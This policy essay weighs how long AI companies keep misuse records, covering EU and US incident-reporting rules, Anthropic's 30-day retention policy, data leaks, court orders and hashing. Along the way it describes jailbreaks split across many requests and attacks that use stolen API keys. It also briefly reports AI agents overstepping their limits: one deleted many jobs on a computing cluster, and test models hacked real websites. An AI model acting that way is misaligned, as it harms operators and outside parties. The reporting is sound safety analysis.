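- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

The initial report covers the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and a description of the material that shows the model's role. The company must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must include an analysis of the cause, with "a description of the model's outputs" and the factors behind them, including the inputs.

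The company could meet this requirement without copying a weapon protocol into the report. It could write that the model gave detailed steps that would help a trained microbiologist, and leave out the steps. The code also lets companies redact information where other EU law requires it.

Signatories must keep documentation of all relevant information they gather about serious incidents for at least five years. A detailed account of the conversation seems to be enough, because the duty refers to documentation of the information, and the items it covers are mostly descriptions and analyses. Someone could still argue that the duty includes the conversation itself once an investigator has collected it. A separate ten-year period covers documents about the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures.

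The code requires some actual inputs and outputs, but these come from the company's own tests. Before releasing a model, the company must give the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. The drafters evidently thought a regulator sometimes needs to see the real text, at least when no user's privacy is at stake.

They also recognised that a company may have lost or overwritten the relevant information by the time it learns of an incident, and gave this as a reason to track information beforehand. The code suggests "privacy-preserving logging" as one monitoring method, but a company can choose others, such as user feedback or rewards for people who report flaws.

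The AI Act's duties for these models began on August 2, 2025. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that the AI Office would be able to enforce them a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is narrower. It requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report to the state consists of the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

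For misuse by a customer, the relevant category of critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The other categories involve theft of or tampering with the model, loss of control over it, or deception by it. A blocked request for a weapon fits none of these categories, so a company could detect many people seeking biological weapons and never have to file a report.

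One exception in SB 53 may give companies a reason to keep the content anyway. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information the model supplied if the public could find it elsewhere in substantially similar form. To apply this exception after an attack, someone would have to compare the model's answer with what was publicly available, which would be hard if the company had kept only a label.

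SB 53 sets a five-year retention period, but only for information that a company redacts from the safety documents it must publish. If a company redacted hazardous test details from one of these documents, it would have to store the full version for five years. It can avoid this by never putting the details in the document.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of a critical safety incident, the same short statement and the same five-year rule for redacted information. It gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that it has. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

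The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that New York had already opened registration for large developers and announced an enforcement unit.

| Rule | What the company must keep | How long | Content or description? | Status on December 5, 2026 |
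|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU terrorist-content regulation | Removed public posts and related data | Six months, or longer during a review of the removal | Content | In force |
| EU code of practice | Documentation of serious incidents | At least five years | Description | Voluntary way to meet duties in force since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Information redacted from published safety documents | Five years | No user content required | In force since January 1, 2026 |
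| New York RAISE Act | Information redacted from published safety documents | Five years | No user content required | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

Illinois's law may do more to change what companies keep. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, the first such requirement in the United States according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who asks how a company handled its flags will need some kind of record. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but many of its duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Congress could override all three state laws, which the White House was urging it to do in March, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

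### A flagged biology conversation in Belgium

Suppose a man in Ghent asks an American company's chatbot how to make a pathogen more dangerous. He gets around the model's refusal, and it produces part of an answer before a classifier cuts it off and flags the conversation. Two days later, a reviewer in the company's London office opens the record.

Several of the laws above have little effect at this point. The conversation was private, so the EU's six-month rule does not apply. Nobody has been hurt, so there is no serious incident to report in Brussels and no critical safety incident to report in California. Section 842(p) does not stop the company from storing the answer. But the reviewer in London may be viewing information useful to terrorists, and would rely on the defence of reasonable excuse.

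The GDPR therefore matters most, and it can support either keeping or deleting the record. The company has a strong interest in finding out who the man is and how he got around the safeguards, which requires the prompts, at least some of the answer and the account details. It has much less reason to keep his unrelated chats about holidays or his health. The answer's hazardous content is another reason to limit how many copies exist and who can open them.

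If the reviewer learns that the user works on vaccines and dismisses the flag, the main reason for special retention disappears, and the conversation should go back to the company's ordinary deletion schedule. The company might still want to use it to train its classifier as an example of a false alarm, but it would have to justify that separately and should remove the user's identity first.

If the company bans him, it can reasonably keep the exchange while he appeals and while investigators look for linked accounts. If he asks the company to erase everything, it could delete the unrelated chats but keep the flagged exchange and explain why it still needs it. A possible future use would not be a good enough reason. Deleting the full text on a fixed date and keeping a short summary for longer would be easier to defend than storing the full text indefinitely.

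If the company alerts the Belgian police, they may ask for the record or obtain an order to preserve it. The company should not assume that its report creates a duty to keep the conversation, the way a CSAM report does in the United States. If it follows its normal deletion schedule, the evidence may be gone before the police act.

Suppose that someone dies in an attack 18 months later and the company learns that its model may have helped. If the company has signed the EU code, it has ten days to make an initial report, and it must eventually describe the inputs and outputs that contributed. It may be unable to describe them if it has already deleted the conversation. The code requires companies to report only to the best of their knowledge and to record what information they lack, so the company could comply by reporting that it no longer knows what the model's outputs were.

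## The case for keeping the full content

The company in the Ghent example could not describe what its model had written because it had deleted the conversation on schedule. People who want AI companies to keep full prompts and answers think such losses are avoidable. Careful attackers spread their work over many requests, and sometimes over many accounts, so no single message looks bad enough to save. Automated flags can be wrong, and a person can correct one only by reading what the user wrote. Investigators also can't list in advance the details they will need, so keeping only a summary is risky.

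Anthropic acted on this argument in June 2026, when it stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its most capable models.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has by default kept every prompt and output from some Claude models for 30 days. The rule first applied to Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, a public version of the same underlying model with more safeguards. Anthropic's *Covered Models* (2026) lists the 5.1 versions of both as added on August 31 and the 5.2 versions on November 9.

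Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their chats. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), whether they bought access from Anthropic directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They could keep ZDR for older models but had to turn retention on wherever they used the new ones. A post by the analyst firm Forrester, *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), noted that this overrode agreements customers had already negotiated, with no way to opt out.

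Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines ZDR as storing nothing after the model responds, "except where needed to comply with law or combat misuse". But that exception mostly helps once Anthropic has spotted the misuse. The June rule also keeps traffic that nothing has flagged yet, in case a pattern emerges later.

Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days, with an exception that it has since broadened. *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* (lebovic, 2026) reproduces the original page, which exempted data that was part of a safety investigation or that the law required Anthropic to keep. Anthropic now also exempts data that its automated systems have flagged, a condition that is easier to meet because a flag requires no human decision. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, the company's usual two-year limit for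 flagged content then applies.

In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said the data would help it reduce false alarms and defend against new jailbreaks and attacks that run across many requests. It promised not to train new Claude models on the data or use it for anything unrelated to safety. In April, Anthropic (2026) had already announced that it had finished an internal report on how new retention policies could improve its safeguards.

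### Requests that look dangerous only together

OpenAI did not adopt a similar rule, but it agrees with Anthropic about the underlying problem. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either conversation could be innocent, but together they might reveal a cyberattack.

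A simplified example shows how much a series of questions can add. Suppose an AI company has one attacker for every 10,000 ordinary customers, and an attacker is four times as likely as an ordinary customer to ask a certain kind of question. The company flags an account when it is more likely than not to belong to an attacker. One such question raises the odds from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000, still far below that threshold. Each further question multiplies the odds by four again if it counts as separate evidence.

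| Questions from one account | Chance that the account belongs to an attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% |
| 3 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 9% |
| 6 | 29% |
| 7 | 62% |
| 8 | 87% |

The seventh question triggers the alarm, although none of the seven would have triggered it alone. A company that discards everything after each answer starts again from 1 in 10,000 with each new question.

The same arithmetic explains why Anthropic wants to compare accounts as well as requests. If eight questions come from four accounts, two from each, every account stays at about 0.16% until the company works out that the accounts are connected. The arithmetic also suggests that 30 days is a compromise, since the company can't use a 30-day log to add up a series of questions that lasts for months.

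The company could record a score for each question, delete the text and still calculate the 87%, but the system would have to assign each score before it had seen the rest of the series. In Houze's example, the question about remote access is ordinary by itself and would get a low score. It becomes suspicious when a person or program notices that it concerns the same company as the earlier conversation, and the score doesn't preserve that connection.

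### When the flag is wrong

The example also leaves out security testers, whom many companies hire to try to break into their systems. These testers ask much the same questions as attackers. If there are ten testers for every attacker, about ten in every eleven accounts with a long series of suspicious questions will belong to testers. Counting more questions won't separate the two groups, but reading the conversations might, because the text may show whose system the person is working on and whether the owner agreed to it.

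False alarms are a problem for Anthropic. It tuned Fable 5's classifiers cautiously at launch and said they would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It later added another classifier and acknowledged that this one flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

People also contest the company's decisions. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and receiving 35,000 appeals, or about one for every 20 bans. A score without the conversation gives the person reviewing an appeal little evidence for deciding whether the ban was justified.

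Retention can protect the user as well as the public. This supports keeping flagged conversations until the time for an appeal has passed, but it is a much weaker reason to keep unflagged ones.

### Records nobody expected to need

The best argument for keeping unflagged conversations comes from Anthropic's mistakes. The company disclosed several in a risk report on August 14, 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes them in detail.

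From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked nothing in the traffic from outside contractors who gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people took part in roughly 133 million exchanges in that period. The setting that disabled the classifiers also stopped the system from recording flags, so nobody could look back at what the classifiers would have caught.

Anthropic could still check for misuse because it had kept transcripts. A newer model run over them flagged 62 conversations outside deliberate safety testing, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse. If it had kept only flags and scores, it would have had nothing to check, because the fault that let the conversations through also prevented the system from creating those records.

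But the gap lasted eleven months. If Anthropic had deleted these transcripts after 30 days, it could have checked only the end of that period. The incident supports keeping content for much longer than Anthropic asks of its business customers. It also involved the company's own contractors, who have a weaker claim to privacy than a hospital or a law firm.

In another incident, Anthropic had no record to consult. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and the agent started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it was not monitoring the agents. This was an accident rather than misuse by a customer, but an investigator looking into an attack would face the same problem.

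The logs were more useful when contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, and had access for about two weeks. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that Anthropic reviewed the logs before concluding that the risk was low.

thezvi also gives an example that should temper enthusiasm for retention. Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs of a test, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. The company noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records on a large scale. Keeping those records made the discovery possible, but they were of no use while nobody was looking at them. Much of Anthropic's monitoring also relies on small samples. For some of its internal traffic, automated monitors check just 0.2%.

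### What the threat reports add

Anthropic's threat reports describe what its investigators found in customers' activity. In November 2025, it documented a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, it had seen attackers of every type it investigated use AI this way, from state services to lone individuals.

In one of these operations, a group of criminals stole an API key, the credential that lets a customer's software use the model, and used it against other organisations for roughly three weeks. Another, a campaign against European political parties and media, ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. A 30-day log would more or less cover both operations.

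Stolen keys are central to Anthropic's case against ZDR because they let an attacker use an honest customer's account. The attacker's requests arrive under the customer's name, mixed in with real work. One request may reveal nothing, but an investigator with a month of traffic might notice that someone has started using a retailer's account to probe other companies' networks. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic says it has seen attackers use compromised accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

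This is the most direct evidence that retention helps, but it comes from the company that wanted the rule. "Several" is also hard to interpret without knowing how many similar attacks went unnoticed or how many Anthropic caught by other means.

The September report also contains details that nobody would think to include in a score. Anthropic traced one espionage operation to a Chinese-speaking group and identified two of its members as undergraduates. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. If Anthropic learned this from their conversations, it would have been lost had only a label such as "cyber, high risk" been kept.

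None of this tests the June rule directly. Apart from one case of distillation, in which someone used a model's outputs to train a rival, every case involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule doesn't cover. Investigators used records kept under the company's ordinary terms. The cases are good evidence that those records are useful, but much weaker evidence of what Anthropic was missing among customers with ZDR, the gap the rule was meant to close.

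The reports also cover only the most notable and novel of the operations that Anthropic found. A better test would run the same detectors over the same traffic, first with access to one request at a time, then with a day, a week and a month of history. It would compare how many attacks they caught and how many innocent users they flagged. Anthropic should be able to do this with the data it already holds. The case for 30 days would be weak if the detectors caught nearly every attack with a week of history, but the company would have a reason to ask for more if detection was still improving at 30 days.

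### Two police referrals and a missed warning

Anthropic twice took users' conversations to the police in the late summer and autumn of 2026. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reconstructs both cases from press reports. In one case, a man told Claude on a Friday in August that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man later told a local news site that he had been joking, and by September 4 police had not arrested or charged him.

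The October case involved the Florida woman who allegedly threatened a sheriff's office. Her first message came at 5:10 on a Saturday morning, and about 20 hours later she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, staff read them, and the company contacted the police. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

These cases show why a person should read the text before anyone calls the police. The label "Threat of violence, high confidence" would describe a joke, a diary entry and a real plan equally well. The Florida woman's second message changed the meaning of the first, and a reviewer had to read both to see that.

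But the two referrals add little to the argument for keeping everything. Each threat was alarming on its own, so an ordinary classifier could catch it without looking for a pattern over weeks. Anthropic may have kept these chats for much longer, but the August referral required keeping the chat only for the four days between the message and the call. A company could have made both referrals even if it deleted every unflagged conversation immediately.

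The February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, is a more troubling case. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, writes that the attacker's ChatGPT conversations had gone to human review months earlier and that OpenAI staff knew about them before the attack. OpenAI already had the content and had reviewed it, so keeping it longer would not by itself have changed what the company did.

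Keeping the full conversation could change a later inquiry. Anyone judging whether the staff should have warned the police needs to know what they read, and a note that the conversation fell below the threshold would mostly record the staff's own opinion. Keeping such conversations for months, even after deciding not to report them, therefore makes the company easier to hold to account, which may be one reason for a company not to keep them.

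### Why customers objected

In a passage of the August risk report that Axios quoted, Anthropic predicted that the 30-day rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests.

The prediction was right. Willing reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because letting Anthropic store their data conflicted with privacy rules, and that Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use. These firms objected partly because of who might read the data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many work under strict rules on who may see legal advice, drug-safety reports or non-public information, and that they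 wanted their own employees to review any flags.

The ARC Prize Foundation runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning that depends on questions AI developers haven't seen, so it requires a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement from every company whose models it tests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the foundation declined to run its verified evaluation when Fable 5 came out, and said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Anthropic had promised not to train new models on the data, but the foundation's rule forbids keeping any copy. The retention policy was meant to make the model safer, but it also delayed an independent measurement of what the model could do.

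Some customers supported the rule. Anthropic's original page quoted the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe praising its approach. But by September, Stripe was welcoming a replacement that would let it keep the logs in its own cloud account.

OpenAI announced in August that it was testing a way to look for patterns across requests while preserving ZDR. Within weeks, Anthropic changed course, and it is now moving eligible customers to a system in which they hold the data themselves. That system still depends on a stored window of traffic, so Anthropic still maintains that somebody must keep the content, even though it has given up custody.

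Anthropic's temporary arrangement is harder to reconcile with that argument. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers may use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal business applications. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check each request, and a known bank is presumably less likely to plan an attack than an anonymous buyer. But a thief could steal the bank's key just as easily, and Anthropic has accepted that risk for months with the customers who objected most.

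## The case for keeping as little as possible

The banks and law firms that refused Anthropic's 30-day rule objected to the data existing at all, which they could do without suspecting Anthropic of bad intentions. Thieves can't steal a record that nobody kept, employees can't browse it, and a judge can't order the company to hand it over. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* distinguishes the promise "we won't train on your data" from the promise "we don't have your data". Only the first depends on how the company behaves in future.

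People who want AI companies to keep as little as possible favor zero data retention (ZDR) where it is possible and short deletion deadlines elsewhere. Some would also delete the model's answers even when the company keeps the requests. Hardly anyone wants companies to keep nothing at all, since US law requires them to preserve the abuse images they report.

Advocates of keeping as little as possible also worry that hazardous content could be stolen. One successful jailbreak is of little use to a thief, but a company that investigates misuse well will end up with thousands of them in one place, along with notes on which ones worked.

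### What a stolen log would add

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. If the harm comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, it is a data hazard. An attention hazard arises when someone merely points out a potent idea, even one that is already public. An attacker faces "a vast search task" in finding which of countless ways to do harm is most likely to work, and anyone who singles out the best options shortens that search.

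A misuse log can create both hazards. The data hazard depends on what is already public. If the model repeated a chemistry textbook, leaking its answer adds almost no risk. But if it corrected a mistake in the user's own plan, the answer may not exist anywhere else. A jailbreak that still works is also new information, at least until the company fixes the weakness.

The attention hazard depends on how well the company has organised its records. Suppose a thief steals 100 million conversations, of which 300 contain hazardous answers. Without labels, the thief has to search for those 300. If the company has scored every conversation for severity and marked the attempts that succeeded, the thief can sort the records and read the most hazardous answers first. A store therefore becomes more useful to thieves as the company gets better at detecting misuse. Bostrom made a similar point about defence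 planning, where conclusions about a country's greatest vulnerabilities are also the most useful to its enemies.

Bostrom wrote in 2011, before language models could read millions of pages cheaply. A thief could now have a model sort the stolen conversations, as the suspected Russian espionage group did with its stolen files, so a lack of labels offers less protection than it did then. But a model can't tell from a conversation alone which jailbreaks the company has since fixed, and an investigator's notes might reveal that. Storing the notes separately from the conversations would be a simple precaution.

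Possessing information can also make its holder a target, a risk Bostrom calls a "knowing-too-much hazard." A company known to keep a library of working jailbreaks gives thieves a reason to break in. Bostrom's paper lists these risks but doesn't estimate how common or serious they are, so it doesn't show whether a leak would do more harm than the records prevent.

### Leaks of chats and images

The app Chat & Ask AI gives users access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reported that an independent researcher called Harry had been able to read 300 million messages from more than 25 million of the app's users. Harry analysed a sample of a million messages. Some users had asked how to make methamphetamine or hack apps, and others had asked for help with suicide. The app's database held each user's complete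 chat history.

The cause was a well-known mistake in setting up Firebase, a Google service that many apps use to store data. According to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026), the developer fixed it within hours of hearing about it. Harry also scanned 200 iPhone apps and found the same problem in 103 of them.

Other leaks have exposed apparently illegal material. *Thousands of AI & DeepFake Images Exposed on Nudify Service Data Breach* (Fowler, 2025) described a database with no password or encryption that belonged to GenNomis, a South Korean image generator. It held 93,485 images and text files, including users' prompts and links to the images they had produced. Some of the images appeared to be AI-generated explicit images of children, which GenNomis's guidelines banned. Fowler later found a similar database from another image generator, MagicEdit. It contained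 1,099,985 records, according to BeyondMachines' *AI Image generator MagicEdit leaks over 1 million images*.

In October 2026, the research group Cybernews found a publicly accessible storage folder containing 17.6 million files from 302.ai, another service that resells access to several companies' models. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reported that the files included more than 144,000 chat logs with prompts, answers and the name of the model.

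Short retention does not always prevent a large leak. Vyro AI, which makes chatbot and image apps, exposed a database that held only several days of logs. But search engines had indexed the database as early as February 2025, so it may have been open for months (Today's General Counsel's *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server*). Anyone who kept returning to it could have collected far more than a few days of logs.

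None of these reports identifies an attacker who used the exposed material. Cybernews found no sign that criminals had taken the 302.ai files. At GenNomis, Fowler could not tell whether anyone else had gained access, and said that only an internal forensic audit could show this.

The leaks are also a poor guide to how secure a leading AI company's misuse records are, because most came from smaller firms that had made basic mistakes. They do show that the company that makes a model can't always delete every copy of a conversation. Chat & Ask AI and 302.ai kept their own copies of prompts and answers, which would have remained even if OpenAI or Anthropic had deleted theirs.

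### When a court wants the chats

Court orders are a better documented risk than theft. In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI and wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. In January 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve all of them, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI had still not said whether it would do so without an order. Wang (2025) then directed it to keep "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user or a privacy law required deletion.

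The May 13 court order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or API customers with zero data retention (ZDR), whose data OpenAI had never stored. OpenAI had promised the customers it did cover that their chats would be deleted within 30 days, but now had to store them indefinitely. This is a strong real example of why somemight insist on ZDR and refuse even a short retention period.

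Within days, the judge declined to narrow the order because it was too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*). The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the two sides negotiated, ended the general duty on September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to a list of web domains the news organisations had identified.

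In October 2025, OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open the chats it was still holding, and only to meet legal obligations. If those chats include a successful jailbreak, OpenAI bears the risk of storing it, but its safety researchers can't study it.

The chats that OpenAI had to hand over came from its ordinary records. In November 2025 it was fighting an order to produce a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, a period that ended before the preservation order existed (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025)). A district judge upheld the production order on January 5, 2026, after OpenAI had agreed to remove identifying details. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of such logs in the ordinary course of business (Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026)). In March,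 the magistrate judge ordered it to produce another 88 million (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

Courts are also seeing the chats of named individuals. Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026), in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in response to government and police requests in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. In one civil case, a teenager sued social media companies over harm to his mental health, and the companies' lawyers put his private ChatGPT conversations into the public record. In a criminal case, a judge let prosecutors use an executive's conversations with Claude about his defence, because Claude is not a lawyer and the executive's lawyers had not asked him to consult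 it.

But deleting a company's abuse logs would not have protected everyone in these cases. Prosecutors obtained the executive's chats from his own devices. A lawyer at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told Waldvogel and De Vynck that police often see chats because suspects agree to unlock their phones. Most people want apps to keep their old conversations, and police can still obtain that history even if the company keeps no separate record for detecting misuse.

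### Comparing the expected harm

A simple model can show when a smaller store is worth what it costs in missed attacks. All the numbers here are invented:

- Ten exchanges a day contain a hazardous answer.
- There is a 2% chance each year that a thief copies the whole store.
- A leaked exchange does 1 point of harm on average, and a leaked request without its answer does 0.1.
- Users plan 20 serious attacks a year, each of which would do 50 points of harm.
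- The company can stop ten of these attacks if it keeps everything for two years, eight if it keeps everything for 30 days, and seven if it keeps only the requests for two years.

A two-year store holds 7,300 hazardous exchanges, so its expected harm from leaks is 2% of 7,300, or 146 points a year. The ten attacks that the company fails to stop add another 500 points.

| Policy | Hazardous exchanges stored | Expected harm from leaks | Harm from attacks not stopped | Total |
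|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all for two years | 7,300 | 146 | 500 | 646 |
| Keep all for 30 days | 300 | 6 | 600 | 606 |
| Keep requests only, for two years | 7,300, without answers | 15 | 650 | 665 |

The 30-day policy leads to the least total harm, by a small margin. Keeping everything for two years adds 140 points of harm from leaks and prevents 100 by stopping two more attacks. If the chance of a leak fell below about 1.4% a year, the two-year policy would do better than the 30-day one. Keeping only requests does worst, but if investigators could stop nine attacks without seeing the answers, its total would fall to 565, the lowest of any policy.

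Keeping nothing avoids all harm from leaks. On these numbers, it beats the 30-day store only if a month of records prevents less than 6 points of harm a year, or roughly one attack every eight years. That condition is hard to meet. It becomes easier to meet if good labels make each stolen exchange ten times as harmful, because the 30-day store would then have to prevent more than one attack a year to be worth keeping. It also becomes easier if a thief can stay inside the system undetected for a year, because the thief would then collect 3,950 exchanges instead of 300, raising the expected harm from 6 points to 79.

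The average harm per exchange may be the least reliable input. If one exchange in 10,000 contained a working weapon protocol that would do 50,000 points of harm, the average would rise from 1 point to about 6. The expected harm from leaking the two-year store would rise to 876 points, and the 30-day policy would be clearly better. But rare disasters could also favor a longer record. If patient attackers are the most dangerous, the two extra attacks it stops could each have done far more than 50 points of harm.

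The model leaves out the privacy of ordinary users, whose data most of the real leaks exposed. Counting privacy would favour smaller stores, since a company that keeps everything for two years also keeps an enormous number of harmless conversations.

### Keeping requests and deleting answers

Deleting the answers may hinder investigators less than it seems, because the company can sometimes roughly recreate them by running the stored requests again in a secure setting. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so the new answer shows what the model could have said but may not match what the user received. The company also can't do this once it has retired the model.

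A thief could do the same with a stolen jailbreak for as long as it works. It would be safer to fix the weakness, check that the jailbreak now fails, and only then treat it as fairly harmless. Even then, it might work on another company's model.

Requests are also harder to separate from answers than the policy suggests. Software that uses a model through an API often resends the whole conversation with each new message to give the model context, so the model's first answer becomes part of the user's second request. A company that saved every request in full would keep every answer except the last. To avoid storing answers, it would have to remove them from each request.

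The policy also affects the user and the company unequally, because the request is mostly evidence about the user and the answer is mostly evidence about the company's product. The news organisations asked for ChatGPT's outputs to find out what the model had reproduced. Prompts alone would have been much less useful to them, as they would be to someone trying to establish whether a model helped with an attack.

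### The cost of deletion

A company that deletes everything immediately also loses the patterns that appear only across many requests. Waldvogel and De Vynck describe a Florida man who told ChatGPT in March that he planned to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend, and repeated this over the following weeks. OpenAI contacted the FBI, which told local police in May. The police found that he had also been sending her anonymous texts, and said that the chats made his threats more credible. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. OpenAI might have caught a single message without keeping any history, but it could not have shown the police how long he had been planning the attack.

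Deletion can also protect people who should be held accountable. At GenNomis, one folder disappeared before Fowler contacted the company. Several days after the warning, its website went offline and the database was gone. This ended the exposure but may have destroyed the records linking the apparent abuse images to the prompts used to generate them.

US courts limit this use of deletion. The agreement that ended OpenAI's preservation order left in place the company's duties under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), which lets judges penalise a party that fails to take reasonable steps to keep electronic evidence for a lawsuit. A company can adopt a short deletion schedule in advance, but must be able to suspend it for relevant records once the company expects to be sued.

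Bans would also be harder to review, because the AI company would have no conversation to read when a customer with ZDR appealed. The customer could supply its own copy of the logs, but the AI company would need a way to check that nobody had edited them.

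## The case for keeping hashes and labels instead

If an AI company keeps a cryptographic hash of each exchange, it can check the logs that a banned customer with zero data retention (ZDR) submits on appeal. The company hashes the customer's copy of each exchange and compares the result with the hash it kept. If the two match, nobody has edited the text, and the company can confirm this without having stored the text itself.

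People who favour derived records would use them for most of the misuse log. The company would delete the content soon after processing it and keep hashes, category labels, scores and short summaries. They argue that much of the work on misuse only requires knowing what kind of request came in, how often, and from which account. The statistics in Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, for example, came from summaries and scores. The argument is even stronger for abuse images, because companies can share a hash with one another even where sharing the image would be a crime.

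The derived records must be good enough to replace the content and much safer to hold. These conditions conflict to some extent, because a record that preserves more of the content is more useful to both investigators and thieves.

### Exact and approximate matching

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length, and the same file always produces the same code. If the function is sound, nobody can in practice find a second file with the same code, or recover the file from its code except by guessing files and hashing each guess.

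Two equal codes therefore show that two files are identical, but not who wrote the file or when. A mismatch shows very little, because the customer in the example might have forged the whole conversation or just lost a line break when exporting it.

This strictness is a problem for pictures, since apps constantly resize and compress them. Perceptual hashes tolerate such changes. PDQ, which Meta publishes, turns a photo into 256 bits. It shrinks the picture to a grey grid of 64 by 64 points, measures the patterns of light and dark at different scales, and keeps 256 of the measurements. Each measurement above the median becomes a 1 and the others become 0.

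To compare two pictures, the software counts the bits that differ. Here are 16 bits from each of two invented codes:

| Picture | Part of its code |
|---|---|
| Listed image | 1011 0010 1110 0101 |
| New upload | 1011 0110 1110 0001 |

Two of these bits differ. Suppose that 16 of the other 240 also differ, for a total of 18, or 7% of the code. PDQ's recommended rule treats two pictures as a match if 31 or fewer bits differ, so these two match. Two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 bits, because half of the bits agree by chance.

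The hashes of a picture and its edited copy usually differ much less than the hashes of two different pictures. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which many normal edits changed less than 10% of the bits, while most pairs of different images differed in more than 30%. For a 256-bit hash, those percentages are about 26 and 77 bits. A company could raise the threshold above 31 bits to catch more heavily edited copies, but it would get more false matches.

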